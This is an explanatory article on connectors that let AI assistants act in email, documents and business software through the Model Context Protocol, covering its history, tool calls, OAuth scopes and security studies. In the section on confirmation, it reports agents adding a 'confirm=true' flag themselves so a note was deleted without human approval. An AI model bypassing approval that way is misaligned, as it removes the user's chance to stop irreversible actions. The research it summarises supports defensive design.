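# Connectors that give AI assistants access to email, documents and enterprise software

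## What connectors are and how they spread from 2023 to 2026

Connectors are software that gives AI assistants access to accounts in other programs. They link assistants such as ChatGPT (made by OpenAI), Claude (Anthropic), Gemini (Google) and Copilot (Microsoft) to programs such as Gmail, the document store SharePoint, the workplace chat program Slack and the customer database Salesforce. An assistant connected to a company's mailbox and accounting software, for example, can find an invoice, write to the supplier to dispute it and update the ledger, rather than just explain how to do so. Connectors began in 2023 as limited trials. By late 2026 assistants could use them to send email, edit shared documents and create business records.

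### The parts of a connection

An AI assistant is built around a language model, a program that produces text in response to text. OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) states that emitting text is all such a model can do by itself. The text may contain useful instructions, but another process has to carry them out.

A connector supplies much of that other process. It sits between the assistant and a source system, the program that holds the data, such as a mailbox, file store or ledger. Most source systems already have an application programming interface (API), a set of operations that other software can request without using the screens made for people. The connector presents some of these operations to the model as tools, each with a name and a description in ordinary language. Anthropic's *Gmail*, the directory page for Claude's Gmail connector, lists tools such as `search_threads`, `get_message`,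 `create_draft`, `send_message` and `forward`.

Searching threads and getting a message are read actions, which retrieve information without changing the mailbox. Sending and forwarding are write actions, which create, change, send, share or delete something in the source system. Creating a draft is also a write action, even if the draft is never sent, because it adds something to the mailbox.

An agent is an AI system that makes a series of tool calls (requests to run a tool) to complete a task, usually choosing each call based on the last result. In the invoice case, an agent might search the mailbox for the supplier's name, open the invoice, look up the agreed price in a contract in the file store, write to the supplier and correct the entry in the accounts. This takes at least five tool calls in three source systems, and only the last two change anything.

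According to Anthropic's instructions for Claude, the user sets up a connector by choosing it from a directory, signing in to the service, and reviewing and approving the requested access. The user can then turn the connector on or off in each conversation.

Vendors have used several names for much the same thing. OpenAI used "plugins" in 2023, Anthropic used "Integrations" in May 2025 and "connectors" by that July, and ChatGPT's settings menu listed them under "Apps" by March 2026. The older names have also taken on new meanings. Claude's settings page now lists "plugins" separately from connectors, so the word's meaning depends on the product and the date.

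### Two forerunners in 2023

Microsoft announced Microsoft 365 Copilot on March 16, 2023, and OpenAI announced ChatGPT plugins a week later. Copilot connected a language model to Microsoft's own programs. Microsoft (2023) described a system that combined models, including OpenAI's GPT-4, with a customer's emails, calendar, chats, documents, meetings and contacts. Copilot reached this data through Microsoft Graph, the company's common interface to the data in its office programs. A user could ask Copilot to tell the team how the product strategy had changed, and it would draft a status update from that morning's meetings, emails and chat threads. The user then decided what to keep. Microsoft was testing Copilot with a small group of customers at the time.

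OpenAI opened ChatGPT to other companies' programs through plugins. Twelve companies made the first ones, including the travel site Expedia, the grocery service Instacart, Slack, and Zapier, which links business programs to one another. A plugin's maker had to provide an API and write a manifest, a short file describing what the plugin did and how to call it. OpenAI's sample manifest, for a to-do list, had one description for people and another for the model. When a user switched on a plugin, ChatGPT added the plugin's documentation to the conversation as input for the model. OpenAI also published code for a retrieval plugin that organisations could use to let ChatGPT search their own files, notes and emails.

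Some worries about connectors date from the same announcement, in which OpenAI reported that its testers had found that plugins without safeguards could send fraudulent and spam email. The company gave users and developers access gradually, from a waitlist. It also expected open standards to emerge for the interfaces that programs offer AI systems, and called its own work an early attempt at one. At launch, though, plugins worked only in ChatGPT, so a company that wanted its program to work with another assistant had to build a new connection from scratch.

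### A common standard and its arithmetic

On November 25, 2024, Anthropic published the standard that took hold, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), created by two of its engineers, David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers. Anthropic's *Model Context Protocol* explained that every new data source required its own custom implementation, which made it hard to connect models to many sources. Under MCP, the maker of a program (or anyone else) writes a server that presents the program's tools in a standard form. The maker of an assistant writes a client that can use any such server. Anthropic released the specification openly, along with ready-made servers for Google Drive, Slack, the code-hosting service GitHub and a few other systems.

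A shared standard reduces the number of integrations needed to connect many assistants to many programs. Without a standard, connecting M assistants to N programs takes a separate integration for each pair, or M × N in total. With a standard, each assistant needs one client and each program needs one server, or M + N in total. *The Convergence of Schema-Guided Dialogue Systems and the Model Context Protocol* (Schlapbach, 2026) gives the example of three assistants and three programs, which need nine integrations without a standard and six with one. For five assistants and 200 programs, the totals are 1,000 and 205.

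The difference between the totals is

M × N − (M + N) = (M − 1)(N − 1) − 1,

and this helps to explain the timing. If there is only one assistant, the difference is −1: a standard saves nothing and costs one extra piece of work. That was roughly the situation of a plugin maker in March 2023, with ChatGPT as the only assistant on offer. With two assistants and two programs the totals are equal. The standard starts to pay when several assistants want access to the same programs, as they did by late 2024.

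The total always falls by less than a factor of M, the number of assistants, so the overall saving is moderate when there are only a handful of large assistants (a little under fivefold in the example of 1,000 and 205). The larger change is in who does the work. The maker of the 201st program writes one server and reaches all five assistants. Without the standard, the company would have to build five integrations or persuade five AI companies to build them.

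Connectors depend on models that can use tools they weren't trained on. Older dialogue systems typically needed new annotated training data for each service they supported. Schlapbach traces the solution to Schema-Guided Dialogue, a dataset of more than 20,000 conversations that Google introduced in 2019. The model received a natural-language description of each service and had to work from it, even when the service was absent from its training data. MCP tools have similar descriptions, so a company can connect an assistant to a new program without anyone retraining the model.

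The number of integrations doesn't measure the work of running them. Schlapbach, who works at Swiss Federal Railways, reports that a system of just over ten agents produced more than 1,000 dependencies between tools. Somebody has to manage those dependencies even if the tools share a protocol. *Bringing more control over your connectors* (2026), from the French AI company Mistral, similarly says that connecting an agent to company data is easy in a demonstration, but most projects stall when they go into production. Mistral built a debugging tool that checks an MCP connection in 11 steps, from reaching the server to opening the session, which suggests that the standard works less smoothly than the formula implies.

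The formula also assumes that each program has one reliable server. Google's own services did not have one during MCP's first year. Outside developers had written servers for them, but users had to find, install and maintain these themselves. Bachman and Berenberg (2025) conceded in *Announcing Model Context Protocol (MCP) support for Google services* that this often led to fragile results. On December 10, 2025, Google began running its own servers, starting with Google Maps, the data warehouse BigQuery and two services for managing computing in Google's cloud.

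### Adoption by Anthropic's rivals

Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) could replace separate connectors for each AI company's products only if other companies supported it, and OpenAI and Google soon said they would. OpenAI announced its support on March 26, 2025, four months after the launch. It started with its toolkit for building agents and promised support in the ChatGPT desktop app later. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI adds support for Anthropic's MCP LLM connectivity protocol* (2025) described the move as notable partly because the protocol came from OpenAI's best-funded startup rival. Neowin's *Google announces support for Anthropic's MCP standard for Gemini models and SDK* quotes the reason given by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that "people love MCP". In April, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, called it "a good protocol" and said that Gemini would support it.

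Microsoft followed on May 19, 2025 with the broadest commitment of the three, announcing support in GitHub, Windows 11, the business suite Dynamics 365 and Copilot Studio, its program for building agents, among other products (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft and GitHub also joined the protocol's steering committee. They contributed an updated authorisation specification, which lets people use their existing sign-in methods to give an assistant access, and a design for registries where organisations can list servers.

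By then MCP had also become easier for people who do not write software. In the first working version, users had to configure Claude's desktop program to start extra processes on the same computer (Willison 2024, *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*). Anthropic removed that requirement in May 2025 by adding support for remote servers, which run on someone else's machines and which users can reach from the web (*Claude can now connect to your world*). It launched with connections to ten services, including PayPal, Zapier and the project tracker Jira, and told developers they could build a new connection in as little as 30 minutes. In September 2025 OpenAI brought MCP to the apps inside ChatGPT, after which both Claude and ChatGPT could use remote servers that other companies had built.

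### Who governs the protocol

Anthropic, one of the competitors, owned the MCP standard until December 9, 2025, when it donated it to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new fund within the Linux Foundation, the non-profit that also looks after the Linux kernel. Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block founded the fund together, with support from Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Cloudflare and Bloomberg, according to Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation*. Block and OpenAI each contributed a project of their own.

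Model Context Protocol's *MCP joins Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) explains who makes which decisions. The Agentic AI Foundation's governing board controls the budget, strategic investments, member recruitment and the approval of new projects. MCP's maintainers keep full control of its technical direction and day-to-day operations. The maintainers and the formal process for community proposals are the same as before the donation. The Linux Foundation hosts the project and provides infrastructure but does not dictate its design.

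The donation therefore addresses the commercial fear that Anthropic might one day turn the protocol to its own advantage, but it barely changes who writes the protocol. Who writes it matters to everyone who builds on MCP. In July 2026, for example, the maintainers finalised a major revision that breaks compatibility in places, so a server built to the new version may need an extra layer of software to work with older clients.

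### From searching to sending

Once these connections were in place, the companies expanded what assistants could do in each program. Claude and ChatGPT could at first only search and read email and documents. Claude was later able to draft emails and then to send them, while ChatGPT gained both abilities at the same time in Outlook.

Claude's connection to Google's office programs shows the sequence most clearly. On April 15, 2025, Claude became able to search a user's Gmail, look through Google documents and see calendar entries. Every example in Anthropic's *Claude takes research to new places* (2025) involves gathering and summarising information, such as finding the action items in an email thread or preparing a briefing before a client meeting. A new feature called Research made a series of searches, each building on the last, across the web and the user's own files. From May it could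 run for up to 45 minutes and cover any program the user had connected.

Connectors next gained the ability to draft messages. Anthropic's *Your favorite work tools are now interactive connectors inside Claude* describes an interactive Slack connector, added in early 2026, that could search conversations and draft a message for the user to review before posting. Claude became able to send email from Gmail in August 2026, sixteen months after it could first search Gmail. Android Authority (2026) reported the change on August 19, along with Claude's new ability to manage files in Google Drive. In *Claude can now send emails in Gmail, even without your approval*, Schoon called Claude's earlier inability to send email a "notable omission". Claude asks for approval by default, and sending without it is optional. Claude can also create and edit Google's documents, spreadsheets and slides, and Anthropic's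 *Use Google Workspace connectors* describes the user and Claude working in one file at the same time.

ChatGPT reached this point some months earlier. Before March 2026 it could only read and summarise material from Google's and Microsoft's office programs. AI Productivity's *ChatGPT Gets Write Access to Google and Microsoft Productivity Apps* reported that OpenAI announced write actions on March 18, 2026. These let ChatGPT draft and send email through Outlook, create and edit Google documents, build spreadsheets, and schedule meetings in either company's calendar. In October 2026 OpenAI extended ChatGPT to Apple's iCloud Mail and Calendar.

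Google's assistant, Gemini, already worked inside Google's own office programs but lacked connections to other companies' software. On September 15, 2026, Google (2026) announced that Gemini in those programs could interact through MCP with Salesforce, HubSpot (marketing and sales), Asana (project tracking), QuickBooks (accounting) and a few others. For example, a user can now consult their company's accounts from a panel beside an open spreadsheet.

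The sequence does not hold for every kind of program. OpenAI's 2023 plugins were already meant to book flights and order food. From May 2025, Claude could create Jira work items and pages in Confluence, a program for shared documentation. This came only weeks after it could first search Gmail and more than a year before it could send a message there. Companies also added write access sooner within their own products. AI Productivity noted that when ChatGPT gained write actions, Copilot and Gemini already had deep write access to Microsoft's and Google's suites.

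The consequences of a mistake probably explain part of this. A colleague can delete a stray work item, but an email to a supplier has already left the company. OpenAI reasoned similarly in 2023 when it limited its web-browsing plugin to requests that fetch a page. It ruled out operations such as submitting a form because it thought they left more room for security and safety problems. But the consequences of mistakes don't explain everything, since OpenAI allowed for food orders from the start, even though they spend the user's money.

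### How large the directories have become

Anthropic opened its directory of connectors for Claude on July 14, 2025, according to The Hans India's *Anthropic Introduces Comprehensive Directory for Claude Connector Tools*. Early entries included the note-taking program Notion, the design program Canva and the payments company Stripe. By December the directory held more than 75 connectors, according to Anthropic. DirJournal counted 369 on June 19, 2026, up from around 50 at the start of the year. That starting figure conflicts with Anthropic's December count, but the directory grew about fivefold to sevenfold in half a year, depending on which is used. It has since reached 1,227, according to Anthropic's directory page, *Connectors and plugins*. Mistral's directory is much smaller, with just over 60 ready-made connectors on June 24, 2026.

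These totals are a rough guide to what assistants can reach, because one entry may connect to a single database or, in Zapier's case, to thousands of programs. Users can also add custom connectors that appear in no directory. A listing guarantees little about quality. Anthropic labels each connector in its directory as verified or community, and warns that verification is not a security audit.

More MCP servers exist outside the directories than in them. By December 2025 there were more than 10,000 active public servers, and the software kits for building with MCP had over 97 million downloads a month. The download figure is a poor measure of the number of developers, because automated systems download the same kit again each time they rebuild a program.

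## How a request becomes an action in another program

When an assistant uses a connector, the assistant's application and the connector's server exchange short, structured messages. The language model chooses which tool to run and what information to give it. Ordinary software then carries out or rejects that choice. The current version of MCP, dated July 28, 2026, defines the format of these messages.

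### Host, client and server

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides the work among three pieces of software. The host is the application the user works in, such as the Claude or ChatGPT app. It passes text to and from the model, keeps the conversation and enforces the user's consent. For each server, the host creates a client, a component that communicates only with that server. The server offers the tools. Someone who has connected a mailbox and an accounting program therefore has one host, two clients and two servers.

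This arrangement limits what each server's operator can learn. The mailbox server receives the arguments of its own calls but not the rest of the conversation, and it has no access to the accounting server. But the model receives results from both servers and can copy details from one into a call to the other.

Until July 2026, every connection opened with a handshake in which client and server exchanged their protocol versions and capabilities (the optional features each supports). The maintainers have removed it (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). Each request now carries the client's version and capabilities, and a client can ask for the server's capabilities in advance with a separate message, `server/discover`. A company that runs many copies of a server can now send any request to any copy (Model Context Protocol, 2026). But the protocol no longer tracks which calls belong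 together, so if one call depends on an earlier one, the model has to copy a reference number from the earlier result into the new call.

### The list of tools

Suppose that on Tuesday, December 1, 2026, an accounts clerk types to an AI assistant, "Find the unpaid Harlow invoice and tell them we will pay on Friday." Harlow is an imaginary supplier. The clerk has connected only a mailbox to the assistant.

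The client first sends the server a `tools/list` request. Under Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the server returns each tool's name and description, along with an input schema, which is a formal list of the arguments the tool accepts and the type of each. The server may add annotations, which are labels such as "read-only". A simplified list for the mailbox might contain four tools:

| Tool | Description | Arguments | Label |
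|---|---|---|---|
| `search_threads` | List matching threads, with the ID, sender, subject and date of each message | `query` (text) | read-only |
| `get_message` | Return the full text of one message | `message_id` (text) | read-only |
| `create_draft` | Save an unsent message and return its ID | `to`, `subject`, `body` (text) | not destructive |
| `send_message` | Send a saved draft | `draft_id` (text) | none |

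The host puts these definitions and the clerk's request into the model's context window, the limited amount of text the model can work from at one time.

### Four calls for one email

The model responds with a request to run `search_threads`, which becomes a `tools/call` message. Without its technical details, the message looks like this:

```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "search_threads",
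    "arguments": { "query": "Harlow invoice" }
  }
}
```

Before the client sends it, the host checks its settings, which may let the call through, hold it for a confirmation request or block it. The server then checks the arguments and the clerk's access rights, and runs the search. It finds two Harlow invoices. Harlow sent a receipt for number 2071 in October, and a reminder about number 2093 on November 24. The host adds this result to the context window and the model chooses the next call. Three more follow:

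```
get_message    {"message_id": "m-512"}

create_draft   {"to": "accounts@harlow.example",
                "subject": "Invoice 2093",
                "body": "We will pay invoice 2093 on Friday, December 4."}

send_message   {"draft_id": "d-88"}
```

The model took `m-512` from the search result and `d-88` from the result of the draft call. Once the server reports that it has sent the message, the model writes a reply to the clerk instead of another tool call, and the exchange ends.

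| Step | What the model chooses | What ordinary software enforces |
|---|---|---|
| Search | The tool and the search words | The host's settings; the clerk's access rights |
| Read | Which message to open | The host's settings; the clerk's access rights; the message must exist |
| Draft | The recipient, the wording and the date meant by "Friday" | The host's settings; all three arguments must be present and must be text |
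| Send | Whether to send, and which draft | The host's settings, including any confirmation request; the draft must exist |

None of this software checks whether invoice 2093 is unpaid. The model inferred that from the reminder, but the company may have paid on November 25. The clerk has not connected the accounting program, which would show the payment. The schema requires a recipient for the draft but cannot confirm that the address belongs to Harlow's accounts department.

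A server can also answer a call with a question, which is known as elicitation. The host shows the question to the user, and the client repeats the call with the answer attached. The mailbox server could use this to ask the clerk to confirm the recipient before sending anything. Elicitation works only if the host supports it.

When a call fails, the model's chance of recovering depends on the kind of error. A request for a tool that doesn't exist produces a protocol error, which the model is less likely to fix. An unsuitable argument, such as a payment date in the past, produces a tool execution error with an explanation. The host should pass this explanation to the model so it can correct the argument and try again.

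### What a tool description guarantees

The model never sees the code behind a tool. It picks `search_threads` based on a definition that the server's author wrote, and the user often has little other information when deciding whether to approve a call. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that MCP has no built-in way to check that a description matches the code.

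Researchers compared the descriptions and code of 19,200 tools on 2,214 servers. For each tool, they asked a language model whether the description and the code agreed, then whether they conflicted, and used a third query to settle contradictory answers. They found a mismatch in 1,907 tools (9.9%), and 35% of the servers had at least one such tool. These totals seem roughly right, because in a test on 400 real tools the method found 97% of the mismatches that the researchers had confirmed by hand, and 96% of the mismatches it reported were correct. Sixty percent of the mismatches were on 8% of the servers.

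The most common mismatch was a description of features that the code lacked. One tool for placing orders on a trading exchange is described as asking for the user's explicit approval first, but its code submits the order straight away. Another is described as converting PDF files on the user's own computer, but it uploads them to an outside service. Some developers may intend to mislead, but Shi and colleagues note that mismatches also arise when developers change the code and forget to update the description.

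Annotations are also the author's own claims, and they may not have been checked. MCP has four annotations for behaviour: whether a tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is harmless, and whether the tool deals with outside systems. If the author leaves them out, the client should assume the riskiest value for each. The `send_message` tool has none, so a cautious host would treat it as destructive. Its author could defend marking it as non-destructive, because Model Context Protocol (2026) contrasts destructive changes with additive ones, and sending an email only adds something, even though the clerk can't take it back.

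A dishonest author can label a tool read-only even if it deletes files, so clients must treat labels as untrusted unless they trust the server. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's two creators, asked during the original review how a client could use a flag that it couldn't trust. The compromise was to call every label a hint and let each client decide how much weight to give it. The project recommends using other controls for firm guarantees, such as network restrictions that stop a tool from sending data out. As of March 2026, no client displayed the labels when asking users to confirm an action.

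Many developers don't label their tools. In July 2026, Trofimov and Novikov collected the definitions of 98,291 tools from 4,838 servers in MCP's official registry for *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026). They found at least one label on 74% of the tools, but one publisher had supplied 45% of them, all fully labelled. Without that publisher, the share falls to 53%. Developers had marked just 3% of the registry tools as destructive. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) examined 1,856 tools and found labels on only 325 (18%).

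### Who asks before a destructive call

The Model Context Protocol recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a tool call. The host can pause for approval before it forwards the call, or the server can ask for approval through elicitation. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that hosts and servers often leave this step to each other.

Researchers sampled 1,000 code repositories from the official registry and estimated that 90% of destructive tools have no server-side confirmation (95% confidence interval: 82% to 95%). They counted a tool as destructive if it could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands, so `send_message` would qualify. Another 9% had a confirmation step that the model could complete itself, for example by adding `confirm=true` to the call. When the researchers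 asked several agents to delete a note from a server of this kind, the models added the flag and no person had to approve the deletion.

The researchers also examined 41 popular open-source hosts and toolkits for building agents. By default, 32 had no approval step, including 16 of the 25 finished applications. In 39 of the 41, a "destructive" label did not affect whether the software requested approval.

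Yao and colleagues then paired every sampled destructive tool with every application, and found that 61% of the pairs would run without any enforced human approval. Adding seven closed-source products, including Claude Desktop and the coding tool Cursor, lowered the figure to 48%. It could fall that far only if almost all the pairs involving those seven products required approval. The problem is therefore mainly in open-source software, although the researchers had to rely on documentation for the closed products. In a larger sample, Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026) found approval steps in only 37% of 1,723 open-source applications on GitHub, as reported in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*.

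The hosts could close most of the gap by asking the user about every tool that lacks a "read-only" or "non-destructive" label. That would cut the unapproved share from 61% to 5%, but it would interrupt users considerably more often. Among tools that the researchers' software flagged as risky but that proved not to be destructive, the share of pairs in which the user has to answer a question would rise from 33% to 83%.

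### Where the exchange breaks

Tool names can cause confusion because they only need to be unique within a server. If the clerk also connects a file store, both servers may offer a tool named `search`, and the host should tell them apart, for instance by adding a server prefix. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, found repeated tool names in 73% of 10,831 servers. They also found that the wording of a description affects which server the model chooses. Among servers with equivalent functions, the model chose one whose description met their quality standard 72% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance.

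Descriptions also affect which arguments the model supplies. Wang and colleagues found incorrect explanations of what an argument means in 3,449 servers, about a third of the sample. A schema catches a missing argument or one of the wrong type, but not an incorrect explanation. Suppose the mailbox server's author wrote that `query` accepts ordinary questions, when it only matches exact words. The model might search for "unpaid Harlow invoice", find nothing because no email contains the word "unpaid", and tell the clerk there is no such invoice.

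Each additional server also takes up space in the context window. The median server in Trofimov and Novikov's census had 11 tools, so ten such servers would add about 110 definitions before the user typed anything. *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks* (2025) reports developers' complaints about prompts of roughly 11,700 tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes), with MCP instructions making up 40% of the tokens. A long list of tools leaves less room for the user's emails and contains more tools that the model could mistake for one another.

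Loading tools on demand reduces the clutter. The host keeps the full catalogue outside the context window and gives the model a single tool for searching it. For the Harlow request, the model might search for "read and send email". The host would then add the full definitions of the best few matches, and the model would call them as usual. This takes an extra step, and the model may never find a tool whose description doesn't match its search. Wang and colleagues note that such methods depend on accurate descriptions as much as choosing from a complete list does.

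Results take up the same limited space. If a search returned the full text of 300 emails, the host might have to cut the result short and could lose the reminder about invoice 2093. The mailbox tools avoid this by listing the matches first and then fetching one message at a time. MCP also lets a server return a link to a document instead of its contents.

The tools may also change after the user has approved them. A server can add or remove tools or reword their definitions, and should then notify subscribed clients so that they can fetch the new list. Whether the user gets another chance to approve depends on the host. The operator of a remote server can also replace the code behind a tool without changing its definition, which leaves the client no change to detect.

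If the connection drops after the server has emailed Harlow but before its reply reaches the client, the client has no confirmation that the email went out. Under the July 2026 version, the client has to make the request again as a new one. Trofimov and Novikov describe how a payment tool can pay an invoice twice this way, when the first payment goes through but the acknowledgement never arrives. Assuming that the first attempt worked is no safer, because the invoice may remain unpaid if it failed.

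MCP's label for calls that are harmless to repeat is of limited help because it does not give each intended action a unique ID, which would let the server recognise a second attempt. Sending a saved draft has some protection against repetition, since a well-written server would refuse to send `d-88` twice. A tool that took the recipient and text directly would need another safeguard.

### Servers in the field

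Trofimov and Novikov tried to contact all 9,234 remote servers in the official registry. Only 4,838 (52%) returned any tools, and most of the others failed to connect.

In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) looked for security flaws in servers that anyone can reach over the internet. Over four rounds in July 2026, Padilla confirmed 640 working servers, tested 414 of them and reported 68 vulnerabilities. The 640 servers had 687 tools that appeared to let a caller run commands on the server's computer without logging in.

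Padilla found that 380 of the 414 servers tested (92%) did not use OAuth, the standard that lets a user authorize one program to act in another without handing over a password. Some of these servers still required a key or other credential. In only one round did Padilla count the servers that let callers use tools with no credential at all, and there were 106 of 464 (23%). The 92% may be too high for servers in general, because Padilla left out servers that rejected the test requests, and these were probably better protected.

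Of the 464 servers that Padilla found on July 21, 193 (42%) had disappeared three days later, which suggests that many were experiments or temporary deployments. The study is therefore better evidence about the risk of adding an unfamiliar server from the web than about the connectors that large companies maintain for their own products. It also leaves out servers that run on the user's own computer.

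Companies that use MCP internally have more trouble with maintenance. *Understanding How Enterprises Adopt the Model Context Protocol for LLM-Driven Software Engineering* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 20 practitioners at eight internet and financial companies. All 20 considered MCP critical or beneficial to their work, as might be expected of people chosen for their experience with it. They also agreed that the hardest part of fixing a fault was finding it. The failure can originate in the model, the host, the server or the source system, and the practitioners lacked standard tools for tracing it.

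Several participants complained that keyword matching triggered irrelevant tools. In MCP, the model chooses which tool to use, so the matching was probably a feature of the companies' own host software. Another participant described a ten-step task that paused at the fifth step for more information and then sometimes restarted from the first. If the earlier steps include write actions, a restart may repeat them. Permissions were often coarse. Only 30% of the teams could control access to individual operations, and most of the others distinguished only between administrators and regular users.

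## Whose authority the assistant acts under

When the accounts clerk's assistant searched for the Harlow invoice, the mailbox server checked the clerk's access rights. The assistant has no mailbox of its own, so it used authority the clerk had delegated to it when connecting the mailbox, perhaps months earlier. The terms of that delegation determine what the assistant can reach and whose name appears in the records afterwards.

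### Signing in and granting access

Most large services handle the loan through the OAuth standard. A user connecting a mailbox goes through these steps:

1. The user picks the mailbox in the assistant's list of connectors and selects "Connect".
2. The assistant opens a sign-in page run by the source system, such as Google or Microsoft. The user types the password there, so the assistant's maker never sees it.
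3. The source system shows a consent screen with the name of the program and the scopes it wants. A scope is a named range of operations, such as reading mail.
4. The user accepts, and the source system sends the browser back with a short-lived code.
5. The connector exchanges the code for an access token, a digital credential that it presents with every later call. It often receives a refresh token too, which it can use to get new access tokens without involving the user.

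Chinthareddy (2025), in *Enterprise Identity Integration for AI-Assisted Developer Services*, built this sequence for a coding assistant and an MCP server. The server rejected the first call because it had no token. The assistant's software then fetched the server's public file listing accepted sign-in services and opened the sign-in page. On later calls, the server checked the token's scopes against the requested tool. In the paper's example, a developer can search documentation and code, while a contractor can search only documentation.

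Access tokens usually expire quickly. According to Anthropic, those in Claude's Microsoft 365 connector last 60 to 90 minutes by default, but a refresh token expires only after 90 days without use. A clerk who uses the connector every week may therefore not have to sign in again.

The user or an administrator can revoke the grant in the source system. The connector then can't get new access tokens, although an existing one may keep working. Chinthareddy's server checked tokens in about 5 milliseconds, using stored keys and without contacting the sign-in service. A server built this way can't detect a revocation, so it will accept the old token until it expires. Revoking the grant also doesn't remove what the assistant has already read. Claude, for example, keeps the results of tool calls made in stored chats.

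### How much a Gmail scope covers

The consent screen gives the user less control than it appears to, because scopes can be broad. Google offers these four for Gmail, among others:

| Scope | Read existing mail | Manage drafts | Send mail |
|---|---|---|---|
| `gmail.readonly` | yes | no | no |
| `gmail.send` | no | no | yes |
| `gmail.compose` | no | yes | yes |
| `gmail.modify` | yes | yes | yes |

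Every scope in the table that allows drafts also allows sending. A connector whose only write tool saves drafts must still ask for permission to send, and the user has to trust the connector's maker not to use that permission. Google also doesn't offer a scope limited to one folder, one sender or the past month, so a user who wants help with Harlow's invoices has to give the connector access to the whole mailbox.

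Google ranks its scopes by sensitivity and places reading mail above sending it. Programs that read mail and pass it through their own servers must undergo a security assessment, which Google doesn't require for programs that use only `gmail.send`. The ranking makes sense for privacy, since a mailbox may hold years of correspondence, but it's a poor guide to which actions a user can undo.

Microsoft divides the same operations differently. Saving a draft in Outlook requires the `Mail.ReadWrite` permission, while sending requires `Mail.Send`. A company can therefore grant a connector permission to save drafts but not to send them, although `Mail.ReadWrite` also lets the connector move messages to the Deleted Items folder.

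### Acting as a user, as an application or through a shared login

The clerk's connector has delegated access, so it acts on behalf of a signed-in user and can't reach anything that user couldn't. A program can also act under its own identity with no user signed in. Microsoft illustrates the difference with a permission called `Files.Read.All`, which has a delegated form and an application form. The delegated form lets a program read every file that the signed-in user can open, while the application form lets it read every file in the organisation. Generally, only an administrator can grant the application form.

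Companies use application access for jobs that run with nobody present. *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (Kumar, Wang and Manoharan, 2026) describes a checkpoint through which one company's assistants reach dozens of MCP servers. The Office 365 server has two kinds of caller. An employee who asks for a summary of unread mail should see only their own mailbox. A nightly program that compiles the team's calendar signs in with its own account and must not be able to act as any employee.

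Some connectors instead use a shared credential, one login for many people. A company can set up a custom connector in Claude that sends the same key with every request, whoever is asking. Anthropic warns that such a connector can access whatever the shared credential can access. If the clerk's company connected its accounting program through the finance director's login, the clerk could ask the assistant about salaries and get an answer. The accounting program would receive only the director's login, so it could not apply the limits on the clerk's access.

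Kumar and colleagues' gateway first checks whether the employee has permission to use the shared account. Everyone who passes can do anything the account's rights and the available tools allow, so the company has to set those rights with the least trusted of these employees in mind.

### One administrator's consent for everyone

Many employees never choose which scopes to accept, because an administrator has done it for them. In Microsoft Entra, which manages sign-in and access for organisations using Microsoft 365, an administrator can grant a program's permissions for the whole organisation. Users then normally see no consent prompt for that program. Claude's Microsoft 365 connector requires this administrator approval before anyone can connect a work or school account.

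Microsoft has been moving more of these decisions to administrators. Its *Upcoming Secure by Default Settings Changes for Exchange and Teams APIs* announced a default policy, effective from late 2025, that requires administrator consent before outside programs can reach mail, Teams chats and meetings. Microsoft (2026) extended the default to more mail permissions from June 2026. Organisations that had set their own consent policies were unaffected.

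An administrator can probably judge an unfamiliar program better than the clerk can, but has to decide for everyone at once. Microsoft advises administrators to refuse consent unless they understand who controls the program and why it requests the permissions. According to OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*, the confirmation screen has no checkboxes for individual permissions, so the administrator must accept or cancel the whole request. In ChatGPT, however, administrators can remove some permissions from the request before reaching that screen.

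According to Anthropic, the version of Claude's connector that companies configure through Claude Desktop requests write permissions such as `Mail.Send`, and accepting the request makes write actions available to every user of the connector in the organisation. An administrator who wants only read access has to accept everything and then revoke the write permissions one by one. To give write access to only a few employees, the administrator has to grant it to each of them separately, because Entra can't make this kind of grant to a group.

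If the company removes write access from the connector's configuration but leaves the consent in place, Entra continues to issue tokens with all the scopes the administrator approved earlier. To stop this, the administrator has to revoke the consent.

### Three limits on every action

Consent is only one of the limits on a connected assistant. Let U be the set of actions that the user may take in the source system, S the actions that the scopes cover, and W the actions that the workspace has enabled, meaning the company's own settings inside ChatGPT or Claude. Then

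possible actions = U ∩ S ∩ W,

where ∩ stands for the overlap between sets. An action is possible only if it belongs to all three.

Suppose the clerk's company uses Microsoft 365. An administrator has consented to the connector's permissions and then revoked the one for changing mailbox settings. In the assistant's own settings, the administrator has blocked sending mail and deleting files. Here is what happens to six actions:

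| Action | U: may the clerk do it? | S: do the scopes cover it? | W: has the workspace enabled it? | Possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read Harlow's reminder | yes | yes (`Mail.Read`) | yes | yes |
| Save a draft reply | yes | yes (`Mail.ReadWrite`) | yes | yes |
| Send the reply | yes | yes (`Mail.Send`) | no | no |
| Create an inbox rule | yes | no (`MailboxSettings.ReadWrite` revoked) | yes | no |
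| Open the payroll spreadsheet | no | yes (`Files.Read.All`) | yes | no |
| Delete Harlow's contract from a folder the clerk can only read | no | yes (`Files.ReadWrite.All`) | no | no |

The clerk's rights allow the first four actions. The scopes exclude the inbox rule, and the workspace settings block sending. The assistant can read the reminder and draft a reply, but the clerk has to send it.

Microsoft checks each request against the user's own permissions and the scopes granted to the connector, while the assistant's maker enforces any further limits on the assistant. Those further limits don't constrain a thief who has copied a token for the mailbox. The thief could also send the reply, because the user's permissions and the connector's scopes both allow it. The maker's limits matter more in Gmail, where any scope that allows drafting also allows sending.

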